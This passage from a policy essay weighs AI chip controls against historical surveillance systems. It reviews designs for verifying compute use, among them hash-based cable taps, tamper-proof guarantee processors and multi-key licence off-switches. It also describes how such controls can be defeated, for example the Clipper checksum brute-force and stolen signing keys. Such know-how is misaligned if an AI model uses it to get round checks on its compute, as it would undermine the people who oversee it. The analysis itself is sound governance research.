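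The remaining dispute is whether the agencies should need a warrant to search for an American. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous writer Locke Step, compares these searches with the wiretaps of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. An inspector general later found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the applications for those wiretaps. Locke Step argues that the case shows the value of applying to a judge, though some people take it as proof that judges are a poor safeguard. In Locke Step's view, the inspector general could find the errors because officials had sworn to their reasons in writing, whereas a database search leaves only a log entry. The ruling on filters seems to make even the log entry uncertain.

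### Bank reports on customers

Rules against money laundering make private companies watch their customers. Under a 1970 law, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything that looks suspicious, and they may not tell customers when they file a suspicious-activity report. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Treasury received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports, about 70,000 a day in total.

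When officials set the $10,000 limit, it was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Inflation has brought ever smaller transactions under the rule without a vote in Congress. A fixed limit on training compute would likewise cover more training runs as companies spent more on chips.

The benefits look small for a system of this size. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of such money, probably around 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the effect on criminal finances at under 0.1 per cent and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the sums recovered. These figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money exists, but even if authorities recovered ten times as much,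 they would miss nearly all of it. The figures also leave out crimes people did not attempt because they could not hide the proceeds, and cases police solved with help from bank reports.

The most common complaint is that banks protect themselves by closing the accounts of customers who seem risky, such as charities that work in war zones and companies that send migrants' money home. A democracy has also used the system for a political purpose. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of protesters who were blockading Ottawa over Covid rules. The banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order. A public inquiry found that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not.

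Canada did this with systems it already had. Banks already had to identify their customers and report to the authorities, so the government only had to give them a list and an instruction. Critics fear that a register of everyone who rents AI chips could be reused in the same way.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors count it, put seals and cameras on stores, and take swabs that can reveal a few particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. The agency has a few hundred inspectors, spends roughly €150 million a year on this work, and is overseen by a board of 35 countries.

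The International Atomic Energy Agency's best-known success came in North Korea in 1992, when its laboratory analysis indicated that the government had separated plutonium several times, rather than once as it had claimed. The agency's failures mostly involved sites that governments had not declared. Iraq built up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya's programme came to light only when its government gave it up in 2003. Syria was well on the way to finishing a reactor that inspectors had never seen when Israel bombed it in 2007.

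After Iraq, the agency wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which more than 140 countries have brought into force. It gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice, and requires governments to declare some research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where it involves no nuclear material. Inspection therefore spread from materials towards knowledge, as critics expect AI controls to do, but it stopped far short of private life. Ordinary people in countries with safeguards never meet an inspector, and no government is known to have used the agency's findings to persecute its citizens.

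The documented misuse of inspections was against states. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi government through a separate UN team inspecting Iraq for other banned weapons. A government that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres would have to expect similar spying.

Rival powers have also accepted each other's inspectors for long periods. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is the closest precedent for the resident inspectors that the MIRI agreement calls for. But the inspectors at these plants were looking for objects many metres long and did not need to know what anyone there was thinking or writing.

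Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspections helped limit the spread, but so did alliances, the cost of a bomb and the difficulty of getting the material. The record cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government decrypt them. The NSA designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret. Officials would split each chip's unique key into two halves and give one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves. During a call, the chip sent out the call's own key in encrypted form, and anyone with both halves of the chip's key could decrypt it.

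The receiving chip would work only if a 16-bit checksum showed that the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 combinations. A user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the hardware he tested. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would find nothing useful in the block.

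Civil-liberties groups objected that the same executive branch would hold both halves of every key. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy phones that the US government could tap. Hardly anyone apart from the government bought the chip, and by 1996 the plan had failed. The episode therefore offers no evidence about whether officials would have abused the keys, but it does show how an elaborate control can fail through one weak check once somebody who wants to defeat it has the device.

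Today's proposals for AI chips differ from Clipper in purpose. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that would report their location, prove what kind of job they ran, or stop working without a valid licence. These functions don't require reading anyone's messages, and the high-end chips involved made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and help suppress legitimate activities. They want rules on who may see the information and what those people may do with it.

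Clipper's opponents also benefited from buyers being free to choose another product, which they did. A treaty that covered every advanced AI chip would remove that choice, so opponents of chip controls would have to succeed before governments signed it.

### Controlled medicines and the war on drugs

Alexander compares chip rules with the rules for medicines such as Xanax. The medicine rules include a database where doctors across the state can look up sales to patients. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of a month's supply at only $14, so the rules have not made the drug expensive, but they cause a great deal of irritation through extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

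The comparison holds up well for factories and wholesalers. A federal database follows opioid painkillers from the manufacturer to the pharmacy, and nobody has shown that it oppresses anyone. It also didn't prevent an epidemic of overdoses. The *Washington Post* analysed the data in 2019 and found that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, during the epidemic. The government had the figures all along but was slow to act on them, and a chip register could fail in the same way.

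Oregon required police to get a court order before looking anyone up in its prescription database, which doctors use to protect patients. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) demanded records with subpoenas it had issued itself, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode the state's rule. DEA investigators no longer had to persuade a judge before getting patients' records.

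Alexander himself counts street searches among the results of the ban on cocaine. In 2011 police in New York City recorded about 685,000 street stops, many of them in search of guns as well as drugs. Nearly nine in ten led to neither an arrest nor a summons, and a federal judge later ruled that the way police used the stops was unconstitutional.

Drug enforcement also produced a forerunner of the NSA's telephone programme. From 1992 the DEA secretly collected records of nearly all calls from the United States to countries it linked to drug trafficking, eventually more than 100 of them. The agency used its own subpoenas, without a court's approval, and stopped only in 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Alexander doesn't mention this case. It is the most damaging to his argument because the surveillance reached millions of people who had nothing to do with drugs.

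Chip rules would follow the quieter path if officials could keep a clear line between AI chips and other chips. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's website, argued about whether they could. One pointed out that regulators enforce arbitrary lines all the time, such as the limit on rodent hairs in apple butter. Another replied that nobody will pay extra for hairier apple butter, whereas chipmakers would immediately design a chip just below the limit. That chip would become the cheapest way to train AI, and officials would widen the definition to cover it.

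The US government has expanded legal definitions before to cover products designed to get around them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia released versions with slower connections that met the rules, and a year later the department changed the rules to cover them. Drug law changed in a similar way. Chemists altered banned molecules slightly to make them legal, and in 1986 Congress extended the ban to any substance that was "substantially similar" and meant for human consumption. Both examples support the reader's prediction that definitions expand, but not the further fear that officials would end up regulating every computer, since the chip rules still concentrate on powerful hardware.

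### Evidence from larger studies

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest, since people protest more on fine days. Weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

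The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, for private customers as well as for the government. Repression and innovation supported each other, which undermines the idea that a police state must fall behind in technology. But the study covers only one country, which was authoritarian before it bought any of the cameras. It shows that such technology can help a regime stay in power, not that it would make a democracy authoritarian.

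Surveillance can change behaviour even if officials never act on what they see. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits dropped abruptly after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, and the earlier upward trend turned into a decline. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble. Neither study could show who had stayed away or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Still, both found a decline, in Penney's case in something as harmless as reading an encyclopedia.

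The damage can last for decades. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited far more informers in some districts than in others. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Long after reunification, people in the counties that had had more informers trusted one another less and had lower incomes. Stasi informers informed on colleagues and friends, so a camera or a cable tap might do less harm to trust between people, though it might still harm their trust in the state.

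Emergency powers matter because governments may adopt AI controls in a crisis. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk were 2 per cent a year, it would rise to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. Some leaders may also declare an emergency because they already intend to weaken the courts and the press. In those cases the emergency is not the original cause of the erosion, but such leaders could still use emergency powers designed for AI to carry out their plans.

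### Which features went with abuse

Four features come up repeatedly as explanations for abuse: secrecy, breadth, a single overseer, and watching people instead of objects. The table compares them across the five systems that ran long enough to judge.

| System | Secrecy | Breadth | Overseers | What officials watched | Documented misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | Whole programme, until 2013 | Nearly everyone | Mainly one secret court | People | Daily checks on numbers that did not qualify |
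| Section 702 | Public law, secret rulings | Foreign targets and anyone in touch with them | The same court, Congress and auditors | People, including content | Over 278,000 improper searches in about two years |
| Bank reports | Public rules, secret reports | Nearly everyone with an account | Regulators, with courts afterwards | People | Protesters' accounts frozen |
| Nuclear safeguards | Public rules, mostly confidential findings | A few industries | A board of 35 countries | Objects | None known against citizens |
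| Controlled medicines | Public rules | Drug companies, pharmacies and patients | Federal and state agencies, with courts | Pills and patients | Patients' records taken without a judge's order |

Five cases are too few to show which feature caused the harm. Four features, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, and most do not occur among these cases. Nuclear safeguards differ from the telephone programme in all four features, so any of the four could explain the safeguards' clean record.

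Counts of abuse are also misleading. Section 702 has the longest list of violations partly because judges and auditors kept looking for them and the law requires yearly statistics. China publishes nothing comparable about its cameras. A regime with no recorded abuses may be well behaved or may have nobody to record them, and comparisons that ignore this will favour the most secretive governments.

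Changes within a single system are better evidence than comparisons between systems, because more of the background stays the same. When regulating medicines, one agency handled both pills and patients' records, and the privacy dispute was about the patients. Under Section 702, logged searches fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025 as the rules became stricter, although the power to collect messages remained and the number of targets grew. Rules can therefore restrain officials who hold a dangerous power, at least while somebody can check the logs.

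The telephone programme suggests that the usual distinction between content and other data gives governments too much latitude. Its analysts heard no conversations, but a list of everyone a person calls can reveal an illness, an affair or a journalist's source. A chip register that names a few hundred companies is much closer to the nuclear inspector's list of fuel rods than to those call records. Once it also records which customers rented the chips and for what, it starts to resemble the bank reports. A tap that exposes what users type would be more intrusive than the telephone programme was.

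## Designs meant to make the apparatus hard to abuse

Officials who misused earlier surveillance systems could usually see more than their task required, and few outsiders could check how they used the information. Engineers and lawyers have proposed AI controls that would show inspectors less and that no government could use alone. Most of the technical proposals are designed for two rival states watching each other. Citizens also need protection from the government of the country hosting the data centre, which these designs may not provide.

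### Checking data without showing it to inspectors

A country may want to prove that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing how it works. Arms-control researchers built systems for this in which an isolated computer analysed radiation from the object and showed inspectors only "go" or "no go".

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapts the idea to AI data centres. A tap on the cable leaving a group of servers would copy the traffic and compute a hash of each batch. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and it can't be used to recover the data. The data centre's owner would keep the data, and only the hashes would leave the building.

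Later, the foreign inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers in the same building. The computers would check that the data matched the hashes, rerun the computation to see whether it gave the recorded result, and check that it followed the agreed rules. If the computers found no violation, the inspectors might receive only the hashes they had picked.

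The sealed area would hold at least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. An answer would leave only if all the computers agreed on it, so neither side would have to trust the other's computers. Both sides would have to trust only a few simple parts that technicians can examine under a microscope, such as glass splitters that copy a beam of light.

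Random checks keep the amount of exposed data small. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who broke the rules in one of every thousand records, however large the data centre is.

This would do a lot to keep trade secrets and private conversations from a foreign intelligence agency, but much less for users who fear their own government. Cankaya assumes that the owner might, in the worst case, be a government working with all its domestic companies. The owner also has to keep the data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. A law or a secret order could then give the host government the same data without involving the sealed computers.

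The questions could also change. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to load new screening software as the rules change, and the draft's examples of forbidden uses include covert influence campaigns as well as help with biological weapons. A one-word answer reveals little about a training run, but it can reveal a lot about a customer if the question is whether they have been organising a protest. The sealed computers could refuse any software not signed by both governments. That would stop a foreign state from secretly adding its own question, but it would give citizens no say over a question that both governments accepted.

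### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the checks into the hardware, using devices they call flexHEGs. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that entered or left. The guarantee processor would record the AI chip's work and sign receipts for it. If three chips contributed 2 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to a model, their guarantee processors could add up the receipts and issue a final receipt showing only that the total was below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval. The inspector would not learn the exact total or the training method.

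If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could no longer issue valid receipts. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper alarm would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely.

A flexHEG could produce receipts and leave governments to deal with violators, or it could block any computation that broke a set of rules. Governments would change the rules through software updates, and each change would need the signatures of several major states. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep their chips running. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", and they count on the signatures to reduce it. They argue that receipts alone would give states no new power to coerce anyone.

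The signatures would prevent Washington from using the rules to block a political campaign's AI unless Beijing and the other signatories agreed, but they would not stop Congress from requiring American owners to hand over their most detailed receipts. Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could compel owners to share information that the device lets them withhold.

The original concept, by co-author David Dalrymple, would have protected citizens much more. Each device would have checked its own compliance, so no authority would have needed to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also have limited what future rules could require, so that nobody could later make the devices report to a government.

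The team came to think this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip's calculations do not show why someone is running them, and a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Authorities would therefore need some information from outside the chip. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations. To restrict future rules, engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and write software that was correct the first time, since nobody could change it later. Even then, Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would agree to limit themselves.

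### Off switches that need several keys

A chip's owner can block a remote "stop" command by controlling what reaches the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore think the only reliable off switch is a licence that expires. The chip works only while its licence is valid, and an authority turns it off by not renewing the licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) divides the same arrangement into a slow process, in which people decide on each licence, and a fast one, in which the chip counts its use against the licence without contacting anyone. The paper concludes that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, so the choice of key-holders matters as much as the engineering.

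Several parties could share that power. If a licence needs signatures from k of n key-holders, the chip stops once n − k + 1 of them refuse. The table applies this rule to five governments.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | One government can license forbidden work |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any three can impose their will on the other two |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | One government can shut anyone down |

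Requiring more signatures makes dangerous training harder to authorise, but it also lets more parties cut off ordinary computing by refusing to sign. Requiring every government to approve a large training run is sensible, but the same rule for a newspaper's AI tools would let any one government block them. Large training runs and ordinary computing would therefore need separate licences.

Petrie and colleagues also propose baseline rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would still apply after a licence expired. Small clusters with slow outside connections could keep running, and so could specific models that authorities had already approved. This feature of flexHEGs would do the most to protect people from their own government, because officials could not stop these uses by refusing a licence. But any loophole in the baseline would be as hard to remove as the rights, and an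 approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later.

Other features can act as off switches even if nobody intended them to. If a chip works only after confirming its location with a trusted computer nearby, whoever runs that computer can disable the chip by not replying. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out one owner, and chips could accept replies from computers run by several states.

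*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, describes an off-switch designed to be hard to remove. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each control a piece of circuitry the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Before approving further use, the authorities would need about 10 kilobytes of fresh random numbers from the chip, and the owner of an isolated data centre might worry that this message could carry stolen secrets. Petrie says the design could require approval from several independent bodies.

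### What engineers have built by late 2026

The components are much more developed than the complete systems. Cloud companies can already process data in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the computer's memory. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that even a malicious cloud operator with full control of the server should not be able to read a user's queries there, and that Nvidia's Confidential Compute extends this protection to AI chips. Researchers have also used such hardware to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's developer.

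These environments could protect citizens as well as companies, because an operator that cannot read a conversation cannot hand over a readable copy. However, researchers have repeatedly found ways to break them, and a government might force the manufacturer to help it get in. They also conflict with the plans for inspection, because inspectors cannot check whether a user was asking for help with a weapon if the encryption hides the conversation from everyone.

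Cankaya lists several working components for the hash-based system. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic, and another group built a small hardware guard that checks a computer's results before they leave. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which could show a computation was correct without revealing the data and might one day replace the sealed computers. In one demonstration, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters reading about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, took 803 seconds on one chip. That is far too slow to prove every computation, but it might be fast enough for random checks.

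Nobody has assembled the complete system or let a hostile team attack it. Memory checks are also immature. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a provable wipe of one rack of servers took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

The complete flexHEG device seems to have made little progress since 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both adding its functions to existing hardware and designing them into new chips, but an existing chip may come from a factory that its owner's rival doesn't trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a closer commercial parallel to licensing in Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers. A similar scheme for AI chips would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The same review reports that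 chips with built-in limits on their connections to other chips do not yet exist.

Cankaya advises the field to give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter the chemistry of a few transistors without changing the chip's visible layout, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. This is a serious problem for flexHEGs, because their guarantee processor would have to be considerably more complex. Cankaya's alternative avoids this problem but requires guards, cameras and regular inspections at every site.

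*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years. They would use simple monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had checked.

### The security-hole objection

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, objected in 2025 that any such mechanism is a built-in security hole. If a distant authority can control a chip, so can a thief who steals the authority's key or a hacker who finds a flaw in how the chip checks it. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a similar argument that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Nvidia has a commercial reason to argue this, because foreign customers may not buy a chip that the US government can turn off. A few days before Reber's piece appeared, China's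 internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

Telephone networks provide some evidence for the objection. American phone companies must build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the wiretap systems.

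Sharing the key reduces this danger. Suppose that each of five key-holders has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. A thief who needs one particular key succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but one who needs any three of the five succeeds about 0.12 per cent of the time if the thefts are independent, which they might not be because the key-holders could use the same equipment. A flaw in the chip could also defeat the mechanism, however well the keys were guarded. One weak check in the Clipper chip let users encrypt calls that the key-holders could not decrypt.

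The damage a security flaw could do depends on what the mechanism does. A stolen licence key could let someone disable many of the world's AI chips at once, or run chips that should have stopped. A flexHEG that only issues receipts has no remote switch to take over, though an attacker could forge its receipts or perhaps read its data. Cankaya's taps send out only hashes, which the owner checks. The sealed computers, however, handle raw data and run programs, and the draft allows practically no leakage from them to the inspectors. Ball's objection is therefore a strong reason to avoid remote switches where receipts would do, but a weaker reason to reject every form of verification.

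### Legal limits

Hardware cannot distinguish legitimate uses of a register from illegitimate ones, so advocates of chip controls also propose legal limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, recommends keeping the controls narrow by excluding consumer devices and other small-scale computing. It also favours reviewing the controls regularly, allowing court challenges to officials, and publishing reports on what officials do.

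Legal limits are meant to protect people from their own government, a problem that the engineering mostly doesn't address. A law could forbid officials to use inspection data in tax cases or political investigations, and courts could throw out evidence obtained that way. An exemption for consumer devices would keep inspectors out of private homes, although it would become harder to maintain as training methods got cheaper.

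Expiry dates need careful drafting. Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed in 2026, because existing orders remained in force. With chips, designers also have to choose what happens when the rules expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could stop working or fall back to its baseline rules. Either would pressure the owner to accept new rules. A true expiry date would return control to the owner, but a rival state would then have no assurance about what the chip did next.

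Publishing licensing decisions could make a selective shutdown easier to notice. If the authority had to publish every decision to grant or refuse a licence, with reasons, reporters could see that a data centre had lost its licence shortly after taking on an opposition party as a customer. Petrie and colleagues add that a licence can serve as proof that the authority issued it, but that proving no licence exists is technically harder.

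These designs depend on judges who can rule against the government and newspapers that can report the rulings. A treaty could require every member to publish decisions and allow appeals, but appeals would offer little protection in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts.

### How Plan A would spread power

The AI Futures Project's plan would keep any company or country from getting far ahead of the rest, partly by making companies publish their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a system in which each country, rather than a single world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could see how it did so.

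A shared limit on computing power and a slowly rising ceiling on capability would hold the leaders back while others used the published research to catch up. Without the ceiling, a leader with more chips might stay ahead, because it could use everyone else's discoveries too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that middle powers would receive a share of the world's compute as a condition of joining. The project's forecast of about ten companies near the frontier by 2035 assumes that governments adopt all of these measures.

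Kokotajlo compares AI in this world to food with an ingredients label, because the public could find out what values a company had trained into its models and choose among similar products. 1a3orn opposes the plan but likes its commitment to public knowledge of how AI works, and also supports a proposal to limit how far ahead companies' internal models can be of the ones they sell.

This spread of power would protect countries from one another, because a government that misused its AI would face others with systems nearly as good. It would also help protect citizens from a company, and from officials who tried to give a public model a secret political bias. It would offer less protection against surveillance, because published training methods do not show which conversations the police have read, and people cannot turn to a foreign competitor that their government blocks.

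### Plan A's privacy tiers

Plan A would make research public but keep people's use of AI private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "obviously" people should have privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. But it is easier to keep a conversation from the public than from a government, and 1a3orn's essay on the AI Futures Project's plan reports narrow limits on privacy from the government.

| Rule for keeping users' data | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Amount per person, for 8 billion people |
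|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | One for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | One for every 80 people |
| No such protection | 100 billion | 12.5 for every person |

If all three tiers were full, about one-millionth of the computing power would have complete protection and about a thousandth would have probabilistic protection. 1a3orn adds that only comparatively weak models would run in the first tier. The caps are there for safety, since inspectors cannot look for dangerous uses in records that nobody keeps. But people would do most of their important work with strong models in the third tier.

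Probabilistic protection presumably means that the provider would keep a random share of conversations. That protects a single conversation much better than it protects a person. If the provider kept 1 per cent, someone who had 300 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of having at least one kept, by the same arithmetic that makes random inspections effective.

AI companies have already begun to make this trade. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required businesses that use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced a programme that would let companies with zero-retention agreements hold the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay suggested another compromise, in which software would warn users when a request looked hazardous, keep the data for review and delete it if the request proved harmless. Most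 users would then not have their data kept, as long as the people who defined "hazardous" kept the definition narrow.

### Safeguards that enforcers could drop

1a3orn's main complaint about the tiers is that privacy is a "completely detachable part of the plan". Plan A has elaborate arrangements to punish a country that hides chips, but 1a3orn found nothing comparable to make the United States or China honour zero data retention.

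Another participant in the discussion applied this to any plan that spreads power, arguing that the governments carrying it out could keep the chip counts, inspections and threats but drop the parts that protect everyone else, and so gain power without losing any safety. The participant thought voters could in theory insist on the safeguards but strongly doubted they would. In the participant's view, only a near-total halt to AI development could avoid the problem.

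The argument is strong, but it assumes that enforcers face no consequences for dropping a safeguard, when the consequences vary. If China stopped publishing its AI research, the United States would lose its view of what Chinese laboratories were doing and would have a reason to retaliate, but it would lose very little if China began to read its citizens' conversations with AI. Research transparency is therefore harder to drop than privacy, because a powerful rival depends on it. For the same reason, switches that several states control are better safeguards than promises about what one state will do at home.

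Governments might find it harder to drop privacy safeguards if they relied on the same protected data centres for their own secrets, but they could also reserve those machines for themselves.

Kokotajlo replied that the other plans also risk a more authoritarian version, and asked whether 1a3orn had a proposal for stopping governments from becoming authoritarian. He argued that Plan A at least does something to prevent this, by putting advanced AI in more companies and countries and letting the public see more. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the present race is safer for liberty, but it does not show that the privacy rules would survive.

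He accepted much wider use of zero data retention and conceded that, even without its ban on open-weight models, the plan would still be better than the alternatives proposed so far. Of the two changes, dropping the ban would be far harder for a government to reverse, because officials can cancel a retention rule with a secret order but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

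That permanence also makes open-weight models dangerous. One commenter expected that without the ban, terrorists would use them to engineer pandemics. One Plan A author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought the defences the plan would build in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

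## Weighing the danger of AI against the danger of the apparatus

People who disagree about an enforcement apparatus are often thinking of different quantities: how likely an AI catastrophe is, how likely tyranny is, or how bad tyranny would be. A simple formula separates the three.

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe, taken here as human extinction, and q the chance of a lasting tyranny. The subscript 0 means without the apparatus, and 1 means with it. A good future scores 1, extinction 0 and tyranny v. Tyranny is half as good as a good future if v is 0.5, as bad as extinction if v is 0, and worse than extinction if v is negative.

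Treating the outcomes as mutually exclusive, the expected score is

(1 − p − q) + qv = 1 − p − q(1 − v)

The apparatus is worth having if it raises this score, which it does when

p₀ − p₁ > (q₁ − q₀)(1 − v)

The left side is the catastrophe risk that the apparatus removes, and the right side is the tyranny risk that it adds, multiplied by how much worse tyranny is than a good future.

Suppose, for illustration, that the apparatus cuts the risk of extinction (p) from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the risk of tyranny (q) from 5 to 9 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as extinction (v = 0), the apparatus is worth having, because the 6 points of risk it removes outweigh the 4 it adds. If tyranny is much worse (v = −1), the 4 points count double, and the harm outweighs the benefit by 8 to 6. The two are equal at v = −0.5.

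The other rows of the table change the probabilities to fit different opinions. All the numbers are invented.

| Opinion | p without and with | q without and with | The apparatus passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% → 4% | 5% → 9% | v is above −0.5 |
| AI is much less dangerous | 1% → 0.4% | 5% → 9% | v is above 0.85 |
| The apparatus is much more dangerous | 10% → 4% | 5% → 20% | v is above 0.6 |
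| The AI race is the likelier route to tyranny | 10% → 4% | 9% → 5% | v is anything below 1 |

The formula leaves out the benefits people lose if AI improves more slowly, such as new medicines. These losses can go on the right-hand side as an extra term, c. They matter most if superintelligence was never close. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this objection to Plan A, and one said that in that case slowing AI would make the world worse for no reason. Another replied that even people who don't fear an AI takeover still have to worry about AI concentrating power.

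### Which numbers each side disputes

Sceptics mostly dispute p₀. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he did not know where to start, and described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, believes superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose Plan A and everything like it.

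Bryan Caplan fears that q₁ is large and also doubts that p₀ is large. The host of an 80,000 Hours interview introduced him as sceptical that AI has a meaningful chance of going terribly. This makes his opposition to world government easier to understand, since he sees little risk of AI catastrophe for it to remove.

Critics of the state accept for the sake of argument that AI is dangerous and expect q₁ to be large. Séb Krier, whose objections appear in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks many people in the West underestimate the horrors of authoritarianism. He would accept a stronger apparatus only with real mechanisms to restrain it, and he sees none in Plan A.

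The value of p₁ is also disputed, because a failed agreement could leave the world worse off. Let b be the chance that the deal breaks down and p′ the chance of catastrophe in the race that follows. Even if the deal were perfectly safe while it lasted, p₁ would equal b × p′. The AI Futures Project's estimate for b is 48 per cent, though this also covers deals that are only seriously impaired. With that estimate and a p₀ of 10 per cent, the deal would reduce the risk only if p′ stayed below about 21 per cent. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's newsletter that stored-up chips and methods would make a later race faster, which could raise p′. One reviewer of Plan A doubts that speed matters so much and expects the risk to depend more on what researchers have learned about controlling AI by then.

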